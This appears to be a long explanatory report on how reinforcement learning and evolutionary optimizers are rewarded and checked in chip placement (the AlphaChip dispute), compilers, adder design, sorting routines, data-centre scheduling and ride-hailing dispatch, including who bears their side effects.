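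They used the 5,000 results to train a neural network that predicts the timing of a layout, then moved the components in whatever direction improved the prediction. On five circuits that the network had not seen, average worst lateness, measured on the finished wiring, was 22 percent lower than with an open-source placer, and total lateness was 51 percent lower. A reinforcement learning placer could use a similar prediction as its reward, although their method does not use reinforcement learning.

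The prediction is also a proxy, and optimizing it too far can make the real timing worse. On one circuit, the real timing improved for about 20 steps of adjustment but got worse after step 22, when the layout no longer resembled those the network had learned from.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts instead of setting its weights by hand. This could capture considerations that experts never wrote down, but it depends on their layouts being good. The paper describes the effect of layout features on the final chip as an open problem.

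Wirelength remains the usual training score. *DiversePlace* (2026) explains that final measurements take too much computation to use during training. *See it to Place it* (2026) adds a reasonable argument for judging a placer by wirelength, because the final measurements also depend on the later software, and a poor routing program can make a good placement look bad. That matters when comparing placement algorithms, but the quality of a company's finished chip depends on the placer and the later software together.

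### What engineers decide and what their checks miss

Unlike a cooling controller, AlphaChip produces a plan that people can examine before a chip is made. Engineers design the circuit, divide it into blocks, set the limits and weights, compare candidate layouts and decide which design to manufacture.

AlphaChip's layouts for the AI chip in the *Nature* paper went through an extra search that mainly improved the orientation of the macros and shortened the wiring by about 1 percent. Commercial software then placed the standard cells. An outside company built the clock network, routed the wires in detail and did further optimization. Mirhoseini and colleagues don't report how many of AlphaChip's layouts the engineers rejected or had to change.

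Chen and Han describe two commercial products, Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus, that use reinforcement learning to tune the settings of design tools throughout the design process. Engineers set targets, such as a clock speed and a power limit, and the software looks for settings that meet them. Such a system can use the tools' own timing and power results as its score, but each trial then takes much longer than calculating a proxy score. Engineers still have to decide how much extra power a faster clock is worth.

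Standard verification is good at catching invalid chips. For example, design-rule checks find wires that are too close together, and timing checks find late signals. In the UCSD group's 2023 tests, three layouts of a very large circuit called MemPool Group had between about 5,000 and 45,000 design-rule violations. When the group randomly swapped macros of the same size in that circuit, every attempt to complete the design failed. *See it to Place it* reports a case where one of three runs produced a layout that the software could not route.

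A valid chip can pass the same checks and still be worse than it needed to be, which may not be apparent without other layouts to compare it with. In the 2023 tests, six layouts of BlackParrot in 12-nanometre technology all met their timing target and had no design-rule violations. Yet the layout that used the most power used 9 percent more than the one that used the least, and its wiring was 70 percent longer.

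Engineers can find this kind of error only by comparing layouts. Google could compare against its engineers' manual layouts from the previous chip generation, but those had taken months to make, and a company that relies on a learned placer may stop making them. A second placer would provide a layout for comparison faster. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, Cadence's commercial placer took less than two hours on every circuit. Engineers would still have to carry both layouts through the later steps to see which one made the better chip.

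## Why could outsiders not settle whether Google's chip placer works?

Outsiders could not run AlphaChip on the confidential chip designs behind Google's main results, and Google has not published a full comparison with rival tools on public designs. Researchers at UCSD tested the released code on public designs, where commercial software and human experts usually did better. Google's researchers replied that those tests left out important parts of the method. Few people doubt that AlphaChip can produce usable layouts, but there is still disagreement about whether they are better than the alternatives and what resources they take to produce.

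### The claim and the first challenge

Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in June 2021 that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported that it beat simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components apart as if they were electric charges. Their main results covered five blocks of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In January 2022 Google released code for the method, with the Ariane processor as the example design.

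By then a second team at Google had challenged the result in a paper called *Stronger Baselines*. Chip-design researcher Markov (2023) summarizes its argument in *The False Dawn*. The first team's version of simulated annealing could swap, shift and mirror macros. The second team added two more kinds of move, including long-distance ones, and annealing then reached better proxy costs than AlphaChip in less time.

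Google declined to publish the paper. According to a court declaration quoted in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), an internal committee found the paper's claims "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, add that they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing, but they don't give the figures.

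Satrajit Chatterjee, an author on the second team, was a senior engineering manager whose job included evaluating the chip project. Google fired him in March 2022 and he sued (Bloomberg, *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead*, 2023). In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the case, finding that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in an unlawful act (The Star, *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead*, 2023). Such a ruling doesn't decide whether the claim is true, and it isn't evidence about the quality of AlphaChip's layouts. According to a declaration in the same case, quoted by Goldie and colleagues, Chatterjee told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. The July 2023 ruling appears to be the latest one reported.

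### Tests on public designs

The UCSD group published its first results in 2023, in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. It used three open designs: Ariane with 133 macros, BlackParrot with 220 and MemPool Group with 324. Preparing each in 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre technology gave six test cases. The group compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, RePlAce, Cadence's commercial placer, a placer from Nvidia and layouts by human experts.

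In the finished layouts, Cadence's placer used less wire than AlphaChip in all six cases, and annealing did so in five. The human layouts were better overall on the two larger designs. AlphaChip did better on timing: its signals had less total lateness than annealing's in four cases, and the least of any method on the 45-nanometre Ariane. The group also tried 17 older public circuits, and annealing reached a better proxy cost than AlphaChip on all of them.

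### The undisclosed starting layout

While studying Google's code, the group found a step that the *Nature* paper doesn't mention. AlphaChip's software used a rough layout, already made by commercial design software, to avoid grouping distant standard cells into the same cluster. The commercial software might therefore deserve some of the credit for AlphaChip's results.

The group tested this on the 45-nanometre Ariane by replacing the rough layout with a useless one, in which every component sat at the same point. It tried three points. AlphaChip's finished wiring was 10, 7 and 8 percent shorter with the real rough layout than with the three useless ones.

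Goldie and colleagues call this test contrived. Placing everything at one point makes the software produce badly formed clusters, so the test could show the harm from a bad input rather than the benefit of a good one. In their own test, on one TPU block, they left out the rough layout and told the grouping software to keep the clusters even in size. The wiring was 1 percent shorter and total lateness 5 percent greater, both small differences. They say Google no longer uses the step in production.

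Cheng and colleagues at UCSD later repeated their test on a 7-nanometre Ariane with newer code and longer training, and the effect disappeared. The wiring was 3 to 7 percent shorter without the real rough layout. AlphaChip's results vary from run to run, so this is weak evidence that the rough layout does harm. The paper should still have described the missing step, but the result suggests that this step doesn't explain AlphaChip's performance.

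### *Nature*'s review and Markov's critique

Andrew Kahng, who leads the UCSD work with Chung-Kuan Cheng, helped develop RePlAce. According to Markov, Kahng has said publicly that he was one of *Nature*'s reviewers. He also wrote the commentary that *Nature* published alongside the paper. *Nature* retracted that commentary in September 2023 because, according to the notice, new information about Google's methods had changed Kahng's assessment.

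In the same month, *Nature* added a note to the paper saying it was investigating the performance claims. The investigation ended in Google's favour. According to Goldie and colleagues, a *Nature* editor told the researchers in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum describing the use of the rough layout. Outsiders still did not have the five TPU blocks or the designs Google had trained the policy on.

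Markov had meanwhile argued that the paper's comparisons were unfair. The six-hour figure left out the time AlphaChip had spent training on 20 other blocks. The engineers it beat had used commercial placers, and the paper didn't describe their experience or how long they had worked. RePlAce is designed to place all the standard cells individually and at once, but Google gave it far fewer clusters instead. Markov also doubted that the timing results on five blocks meant much, because the proxy cost ignores timing and timing varies so much by chance. When the UCSD group trained AlphaChip repeatedly on Ariane, the standard deviation of total lateness was 57 percent of its mean.

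These are reasonable criticisms of the *Nature* paper, but Markov ran no new experiments. He based his conclusion that AlphaChip lags behind annealing, commercial software and human designers on *Stronger Baselines* and the UCSD tests. The computer scientist Patrick Madden also used UCSD's results to calculate that AlphaChip needs 35 percent more wire than RePlAce, as Communications of the ACM reported in *Updates Spark Uproar*. There are therefore more critics than separate sets of evidence. The critics also have professional ties. Markov discloses that Kahng supervised his doctorate in the 1990s.

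*Communications of the ACM* published a later version of Markov's critique in 2024. By 2026 the magazine had added an expression of concern, which states that the article's "content and transparency of disclosure" are under investigation.

### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues made four main objections to the 2023 tests.

Most importantly, the UCSD group left out *pre-training*, in which the policy is trained on other blocks before it is used on the one it has to place. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had not been trained on any games. On Ariane, a policy trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained one reached in six. The UCSD group had a reason to skip this step, since Google's instructions for the code stated that training from scratch gave results as good as the paper's or better. But those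 instructions were about Ariane, and pre-training could matter more on harder designs.

The other objections were about computing power, training time and chip technology. The UCSD group used half as many graphics processors as Google, and 26 programs to collect experience for the policy where Google had used 512. In the four cases with published training curves, the policy had not finished learning or its training had gone wrong. The test designs used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres, where wires become congested at lower densities. The proxy cost might need different weights for older chips.

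### How the 2025 tests answered

Cheng and colleagues responded with a larger study, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

| Google's objection | What the new tests changed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | They used the policy Google released in 2024, already trained on 20 TPU blocks | Google's internal policies may be better |
| Too little computing power | 256 collecting programs, still with 8 graphics processors | Google used 512 and 16 |
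| Training stopped too early | Up to twice as many rounds, and new attempts when training failed | Some training from scratch still failed |
| Old chip technology | They added 7-nanometre designs | None of the designs is a TPU block |

The objection about computing power is not fully answered, although the authors consider all four objections to be. The remaining gap probably matters little. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 Google paper in which extra collecting programs only speed up training. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more graphics processors give better layouts, but that paper tested no more than eight, the number UCSD used.

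The UCSD group's results are also direct evidence that it ran the code properly. Google's published training results for its own 7-nanometre version of Ariane work out to a proxy cost of 0.787, where lower is better. The UCSD group reached 0.761 with Google's pre-trained policy and 0.772 when training from scratch.

Google was right that pre-training can matter. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, AlphaChip's layout needed 48 metres of wire when training started from scratch and 33 metres when it started from Google's pre-trained policy. Some of that difference may be luck, since an older version of the code produced a layout with 37 metres from scratch. Pre-training also let AlphaChip handle a design with 532 macros on which training from scratch failed. But on Ariane, the policy learned about as fast without pre-training, contrary to Google's earlier finding.

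Even with pre-training, AlphaChip usually did worse than its rivals. Cadence's placer needed only 23 metres of wire for the same BlackParrot design. The next table compares each rival with the pre-trained AlphaChip in nine cases (three designs in three technologies), using measurements of the finished layouts.

| Rival | Cases with less wire than AlphaChip | Cases with less total lateness than AlphaChip |
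|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Cadence's placer | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| RePlAce | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

AlphaChip used more wire than annealing but was slightly ahead on timing. It had six timing wins over annealing according to the paper's text, but five according to the paper's measurements. Most of these comparisons used only one layout per method, so repeating them could easily reverse the close results. Cadence's advantage in wire was 9 to 34 percent, which is harder to attribute to chance.

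AlphaChip also cost far more to run. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, training it on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot would cost about $2,100, compared with $36 for annealing. That expense hardly matters to a company designing a chip, but waiting 64 hours for each layout could matter, compared with 20 minutes for Cadence's placer.

Goldie and colleagues had objected to comparisons with commercial software released years after AlphaChip, so Cheng and colleagues tested the 2019 version of Cadence's software on the 7-nanometre Ariane. Its layout still used 13 percent less wire than AlphaChip's, but had somewhat greater total lateness.

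The new study's main omission is DREAMPlace, the newer program Google now recommends for placing standard cells. Cheng and colleagues used the original program because they wanted to test the claims in the *Nature* paper. They tried DREAMPlace on three designs after a reviewer suggested it, but the reviewers later advised leaving those results out of the paper, and the group put them online with its code. The study is therefore a better test of the 2021 claim than of Google's current method.

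### What use in Google's own chips shows

Google's best evidence comes from inside the company. Goldie and colleagues list the AlphaChip layouts in four of its chips:

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium, a later TPU | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion, a data-centre processor | March 2024 | 7 |

They also say that each new TPU generation used AlphaChip for a larger share of its blocks, and that the chip designer MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips.

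Engineers who had to deliver working chips accepted at least 57 of AlphaChip's layouts, which is good evidence that the layouts met Google's requirements. Markov speculated that Google might be using an inferior in-house method on blocks where speed isn't critical. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd. They argue that an efficient TPU is worth far more to Google than a research paper, and say that winning the TPU team's trust took a long time even after AlphaChip was beating human experts. Their argument is persuasive against the idea that the layouts were bad, but less so against the possibility that another tool would have done equally well with less effort. Nobody outside Google knows how many AlphaChip layouts the engineers rejected, how many attempts each accepted layout took, or what else the engineers compared AlphaChip with.

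A test from May 2020 comes closer to answering that last question. Google placed 20 TPU blocks with AlphaChip, with two leading commercial placers and by hand. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing which method had made them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did.

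This blind test is well designed and gives outsiders a reason to take AlphaChip seriously, but its result is the opposite of UCSD's. Both results could be correct. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks, which resemble the designs it trained on, than on unfamiliar processors. TPU blocks may also be easier to fit on a grid because, by Markov's estimate, components fill about 60 percent of their area, less than in many commercial chips. Or one side may not have used the other's tools well. Outsiders can't check the blind test's result, because Google can't show them the blocks and, according to Goldie and colleagues, the commercial tools' licences forbid publishing such comparisons.

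### What outside verification would need

Settling the question first requires a set of designs that both sides can use. They could start with the UCSD designs, and Google could run AlphaChip on them itself, with whatever pre-training and settings it thinks best. That would remove the objection that outsiders used the method wrongly. When *Communications of the ACM* asked Google for benchmark results in 2024, Google didn't provide any. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that people couldn't call the claims wrong but that Google could have published such evidence.

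Tests on public designs would not show how AlphaChip performs on TPU blocks. Google could settle that by letting an independent laboratory test several placers on its blocks under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory could publish the results as ratios, without revealing the designs. The UCSD group already reports its 12-nanometre results this way because the manufacturer's data are secret.

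The comparison would also have to count computing time, including pre-training, in the same way for every method. Suppose pre-training takes 48 hours, placing a block takes another six, and both use the same machines. A company that places a single block spends 54 hours on it. If it places 20 blocks with the same pre-trained policy, the average falls to 8.4 hours. Google's "under six hours" and Markov's complaint about it are both defensible, but they apply to different situations. Annealing should get the same computing time, since it usually improves with more.

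Outsiders would also need complete code. Goldie and colleagues describe AlphaChip as fully open-source and report that another Google team reproduced the *Nature* results before the release. But two parts, the calculation of the proxy cost and the original program for placing standard cells, are available only as compiled programs that outsiders can't read, so the UCSD group had to work out what they did. Goldie and colleagues, in turn, say they asked UCSD more than ten times for the files behind its 45-nanometre results and didn't get them. UCSD says the code and data for its newer study are now public, and other researchers have reproduced its annealing results.

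Finally, the test would have to measure finished layouts and repeat each run. In the UCSD group's nine training runs on the 7-nanometre Ariane, AlphaChip's proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, but total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, so a single run could give a misleading picture of its timing. Google's public version of Ariane can't be used for such a test because it lacks the timing and layout information needed to finish the design. Cheng and colleagues could report only estimated wirelength and proxy cost for it.

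Licences are less of an obstacle than in 2020, because Cadence and Synopsys relaxed their policies in 2022. Cadence allowed the UCSD group to publish the scripts that run its tools, so anyone with a licence can repeat the tests. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* results. Their study appears to be the latest detailed comparison.

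## Can the set of allowed actions make a wrong reward harmless?

A wrong reward can't make the result incorrect if every action the optimizer can take keeps it correct. A compiled program may be larger or an adder circuit slower, but both will still give the right answers. A compiler can guarantee that the program is correct, though a bad choice can still make it much less efficient. In a cooling plant, software could guarantee only the settings, not the resulting temperatures.

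### Choosing which functions to copy

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Source code consists largely of functions that call one another. *Inlining* replaces a call with a copy of the called function's code. This changes the program's size and speed but not what it does. Inlining often makes a program larger, but it can also make the program smaller, because the compiler can delete a function that has no callers left.

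Google's MLGO adds a neural network to LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, to decide whether to inline each function call. Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) replaced only the hand-written rule that made this decision and kept the code that checks and carries out each inlining. As long as that code works, the network can choose badly without changing what a program does.

The goal was smaller programs, which matter on phones. For each inlined call, the ideal reward was

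$$r = S(\text{caller before}) - S(\text{caller after}) + S(\text{called function, if deleted})$$

where $S$ is the size in machine code. Suppose a caller grows from 200 to 230 bytes when it takes in a 50-byte function. If the compiler can then delete the original function, the reward is 200 − 230 + 50 = 20. If other callers still need it, the reward is −30.

These sizes aren't available when the compiler decides, because it produces the machine code later. The team therefore rewarded the total saving for each module, a separately compiled part of the program. The policy's input was 11 numbers about each call, such as how many callers the function had. The team first trained the policy to imitate LLVM's rule, then improved it through reinforcement learning.

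After about 12 hours of training on an internal search application, the policy made that application's code 4.95 percent smaller than LLVM's rule did. The team also tried evolution strategies, which change a network's weights at random and move them towards the changes that score well. With a larger network, this method saved 5.94 percent, but it took about 150 hours and used nearly five times as many parallel processes. Four months later, when both the software and the compiler had changed, the policies saved somewhat less but still beat LLVM's rule.

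If the engineers had accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, the policy would have learned to make programs as large as possible. Those programs would still have given the right answers, but the compiler might never have finished building them. In a chain of 21 functions where each calls the next one twice, inlining every call produces about a million copies of the last function. Trofin and colleagues thought a policy might misbehave in unforeseen cases, so they set a hard limit on how much the code in a module can grow.

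The team also gave up on making the policy understandable. If the policy caused a serious problem just before a release, engineers could return to an earlier network or to the old rule for the affected module. The team had little experience with such cases at the time.

The public version of LLVM includes MLGO, but developers have to switch it on. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses MLGO to inline for size in its Fuchsia operating system, Chrome on Android and its cloud infrastructure. The network in use when the paper was written was trained with evolution strategies and then imitation learning, so it is a reinforcement learning system only in a loose sense.

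### Repairing an adder after every edit

NVIDIA's PrefixRL designs adders, the circuits that add binary numbers. As in addition on paper, each column may need a carry from the columns to its right. Combining groups of columns in parallel is faster than working out the carries one after another, but it takes up more of the chip.

*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy that starts from a valid adder and adds or removes one group at a time. Each group joins two smaller neighbouring groups. Every edit ends with a valid adder because the software adds any missing groups. For example, if the policy adds a group for columns 2 to 6, made from columns 4 to 6 and columns 2 to 3, the software also adds the group for columns 2 to 3 if the circuit lacks it.

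The reward was the reduction in area and delay, and the team trained policies with 15 different weightings of the two. Design software turned each adder into logic gates and optimized it, a step called synthesis, then measured the result. Synthesis took about 36 seconds for a 64-bit adder, whereas engineers could wait three days for a full evaluation of one of Google's chip layouts. With 192 processes running synthesis in parallel, PrefixRL could use the measurements directly as its reward. At equal delay, its adders took up to 16 percent less area than earlier designs for 32-bit numbers and up to 30 percent less for 64-bit numbers. For most 32-bit adders, the saving was 2 to 8 percent.

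The researchers also tested a worse reward. They trained some policies on a simple formula that estimates area and delay without synthesis. By the formula's estimates, the resulting adders were better than every published design in the comparison, but after synthesis they were larger and slower than some of those designs, including one from 1960. They were still valid adders, so the poor reward harmed only their area and speed.

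Even the better reward left out power use, because simulating it took too much computation. Roy and colleagues tested their adders in design software, including a commercial tool, but don't report using any of them in a manufactured chip.

### Building sorting routines from raw instructions

The actions allowed to DeepMind's AlphaDev did not guarantee a correct result. It built short sorting routines by adding one processor instruction at a time, and a single wrong instruction can make the whole routine incorrect. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) therefore rewarded both correctness and speed. A reward for speed alone would have favoured a routine that does nothing. To measure correctness, the software ran each unfinished routine on test inputs and compared the results with the right answers.

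Testing can prove that a routine for sorting a small, fixed number of items is correct. Mankowitz and colleagues proved that if such a routine has no branches (if–else choices) and correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones, it correctly sorts every input. For seven items, this reduced the number of tests from 47,293 to 128.

AlphaDev sorted three items in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human routine, and five items in 42 instead of 46. It saved one instruction in a step that takes three numbers, A, B and C, and outputs the smallest first. AlphaDev compared only A and B, which is enough because an earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C. Without that earlier step, the input 3, 2, 1 would come out as 2, 2, 3. An engineer who later changed the earlier step without knowing this could break the routine.

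The number of instructions was a good proxy for running time in routines without branches. In branching routines that sort up to five items, the correlation between the two was −0.68, so shorter routines tended to be slower. For these branching routines, the team rewarded measured running time instead.

Tests give weaker assurance when they can't cover every case. AlphaDev also produced a routine for decoding numbers in Google's data format that ran about three times as fast as the human version. The correctness reward was based on 80 inputs that covered common uses. A five-byte input has about a trillion possible patterns, so a routine could pass all 80 tests and still fail on an unusual input.

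The sorting routines also had to pass human review. The team translated them into C++, and on 24 January Gelmi (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, submitted the code to LLVM's standard library, which millions of people use. In February a reviewer, O'Dwyer (2022), noticed that the code made unnecessary copies of the function that compares two items, asked why an existing test had not caught this, and requested a new one. The C++ translation had introduced the fault, so testing AlphaDev's instructions would not have revealed it. Klauser (2022) added the code to the library on 8 April, along with changes to the existing test.

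The new routines sorted five items up to about 70 percent faster and very long lists up to about 1.7 percent faster. But on Intel's Skylake processors, most lists of 16 or more floating-point numbers took 0.4 to 2 percent longer.

### A scheduling rule that engineers can read

Google's Borg software assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, so any free processor cores sit idle. The 2025 white paper *AlphaEvolve* presents a new rule for ranking machines that reduces this waste.

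AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary method driven by language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its cycle: a language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, an evaluator that usually comes from the user scores the new versions, and the process repeats. The rule it found for Borg is

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

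where $c$ is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, while also weighing other objectives. In this invented example, a job needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

| Machine | Free capacity | $c$ | $m$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
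| B | 4 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 20 cores, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B comes last because the job would leave it with 2 cores and 56 GB, and much of that memory might never be used. Machine C ranks above A because it has more room. An engineer can work out this ranking by hand and ask, for instance, whether putting small jobs on the emptiest machines leaves enough space for large ones. With a neural network, the engineer would have to try many examples and guess the pattern.

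The formula ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad formula could therefore waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. Google scored candidate formulas in a simulator using past workloads, checked the winner on recent workloads that were not used to choose it, and then introduced it everywhere. By Google's own measurements after the launch, which outsiders can't check, the formula recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. It had been in production for more than a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

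Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning because the resulting code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The AlphaEvolve white paper gives no figures for the reinforcement learning alternative. When Facebook replaced the neural network that controlled video playback with a readable formula, stalls increased slightly in simulation, but Google reports no loss of performance from choosing readable code.

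Readable code lets engineers check cases that are missing from the test data and trace a fault to a particular line. But they can't work out how much capacity the formula will save by reading it, so they still need the simulator and the measurements.

### Readable compiler rules in 2026

Chen and colleagues, who include one of MLGO's original developers, used AlphaEvolve to write an inlining rule in C++. As with MLGO, the compiler checks whether an inlining is legal before consulting the rule. Across more than ten production programs, the rule reduced program size by an average of 8.79 percent, compared with 8.52 percent for Google's neural network. The rule is 143 lines long, while LLVM's hand-written rule is 2,115. For this task at least, an unreadable policy no longer produces smaller programs than readable code does.

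The comparison with LLVM's rule is a little unfair, because that rule must also account for speed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a rule designed for several goals might not stay so short. Speed was also harder to improve, since measurements are slow and noisy. Their best rule for speed made the test program only 0.61 percent faster, and they found it after a newer language model continued from an older model's best attempt.

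Some uses of AlphaEvolve have no built-in guarantee. In one, it rewrote compiler-generated code for a central calculation in a language model and made it 32 percent faster. The rewrite could have changed the results, so software compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns calculations on encrypted data, the evaluator must also filter out incorrect programs, and any error it misses can remain in later rounds.

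Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. Google regularly uses it in designing its AI chips. It also reduced write amplification, the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, by 20 percent. Google Cloud now offers the system to other companies.

### Costs the guarantee leaves out

A guarantee of correctness requires an exact definition of a correct result, which exists for adders and sorting routines but not for a comfortable building. Even an exact definition can leave out something that users rely on. C++'s standard sorting function may put items that compare as equal in any order, but a program that sorts customers by age may come to depend on the order in which customers of the same age appear. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) describes bugs that surface when engineers switch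 to a different sorting algorithm. It cites Hyrum's Law, an engineers' saying that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system.

The guarantee also doesn't cover unmeasured costs. MLGO's reward for making programs smaller doesn't include how long they take to run. Borg's formula includes only processor capacity and memory, so other objectives have to account for any other scarce resource. Google developed the formula on past workloads, and a very different mix of jobs could make it less efficient without causing a noticeable error.

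Maintenance is another such burden. Klauser (2024) restored a simplification of LLVM's sorting code that maintainers had withdrawn because it seemed to slow down sorting of small inputs. The change had also fixed an earlier slowdown. Nobody blamed AlphaDev's routines for this, but people have to keep making such trade-offs as long as the code is in use.

Writing a good evaluator takes work too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. Commercial problems can be harder to define. Google DeepMind reports that the logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its routing efficiency by 10.4 percent. Software can easily check that a route reaches every stop, but it will protect a worker's rest break only if someone has included the break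 in the constraints or the score.

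## How are ride-matching, inventory and pricing systems rewarded, and who bears the side effects?

A bad choice by a marketplace system can leave a rider stranded or a customer paying too much, whereas a compiler's bad choice makes a program larger or slower. Ride-hailing companies mostly base their matching systems' rewards on fares, Amazon bases its ordering system's reward on cash flow, and a pricing system's reward is usually the seller's revenue or profit. Harm to anyone else affects these systems' choices only if it reduces those sums or if somebody adds a limit.

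### What a driver's location is worth

Every few seconds, Lyft's software gathers the waiting riders and available drivers and matches them. Sending the nearest driver to each rider in turn can waste time. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which driver B is two minutes from the first rider and driver A is three minutes away. A minute later, a second rider appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. If B has already gone to the first rider, the two pickups take 12 minutes in total, whereas sending A to the first rider and B to the second takes 8.

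The software gives every possible pair a score and picks the set of pairs with the highest total. Reinforcement learning supplies the scores. It estimates $V(s)$, the amount an average driver at a given place and time will earn over the next several hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn \$300 and another earns \$150, the estimate is \$225. The score of a match is

$$\text{score} = r + (1-p)\big(\gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

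where $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ is the chance of a cancellation, $d$ is the length of the trip, $s'$ is the place and time at which it ends, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In this invented example, the driver is downtown, where $V(s)$ is \$200, and there are no cancellations or discounting.

| Rider's destination | Fare | Value at destination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | \$25 | \$190 | +\$15 |
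| Outer suburb | \$35 | \$150 | −\$15 |

Lyft's software chooses the airport trip despite its lower fare, because the driver will soon find another rider there. After each match, the software moves its estimate $V(s)$ a little towards the fare plus the value at the destination. These continuous updates raised the estimates for Miami around New Year's Eve, when there were too few drivers.

DiDi's earlier system scored matches in much the same way but learned from stored trips, updating every few days or weeks. Qin, Tang and colleagues explain in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* why the company had not simply ranked trips by price. When riders outnumber drivers, that rule serves the most expensive trips first and can repeatedly pass over short ones. Counting future earnings helps because a short trip soon leaves the driver free to earn more.

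It also puts some riders at a new disadvantage. In the table, the rider going to the suburb loses the driver because of the destination. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes this steering as a goal. The company nudges matches away from low-value places and includes drivers' idle time in the training data so that the model assigns lower values to "dead-end locations". Neither Lyft nor Uber reports whether people travelling to such places wait longer.

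### Who gained

| System | Drivers | Riders | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft, 2021 | No figure | 13% fewer requests with no driver available, 3% fewer cancellations by riders, 1% more five-star ratings | Over \$30 million a year in extra revenue |
| DiDi, earlier system | Total income up 0.5–2% | Share of requests answered and completed up 0.5–2% | No separate figure |
| DiDi, later system | Total income up 1.3% | Share of requests completed up 0.4% | No separate figure |
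| Uber, 2025 | Earnings up 0.52% | 2.2% fewer cancellations | No figure |

The companies measured all these results themselves in live experiments, and all four systems went into production. According to Rawat, the reliably measured gain at DiDi was about 1 percent over an already strong matching system.

Azagirre and colleagues write that drivers benefited too, but mention only "higher earnings opportunities". They describe the reward as the driver's earnings in one place and as the trip fare in another, which are different amounts because the company keeps part of the fare. At DiDi, drivers receive a fixed percentage of the price, so their total income and the company's revenue rise together. But a higher total income doesn't show how the money was divided among drivers, and the reward doesn't subtract their fuel costs.

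The average result for DiDi's later system also obscures losses in smaller cities. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-week test in five cities. Drivers' income rose by 2.0, 1.3 and 0.3 percent in the three larger cities. In one of the smaller cities it fell by 0.7 percent, and in the other the share of completed requests fell by 1.1 percent. The researchers suspect that sending the nearest driver is already close to the best choice where drivers and riders are few. They weighted the average by the number of requests, so the small cities hardly affected it.

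### Why an ordinary live experiment misleads

Companies usually test a change by giving it to a random half of their users. This works reasonably well for a recommender, since one person watching a video doesn't stop another from watching it, but less well for ride-matching, where riders compete for the same drivers.

Suppose 100 drivers can each complete one ride an hour, and 200 people open the app. Normally half of them request a ride, so all 100 requests succeed. The company offers a discount to 100 of the 200 people, and 75 of those request a ride, along with 50 of the others. With 125 requests for 100 drivers, each request has an 80 percent chance of success. The discounted group gets 60 rides and the other group gets 40, so the discount appears to increase rides by 50 percent. But if everyone received the discount, 150 people would compete for the same 100 rides, and the total number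 of rides would not increase.

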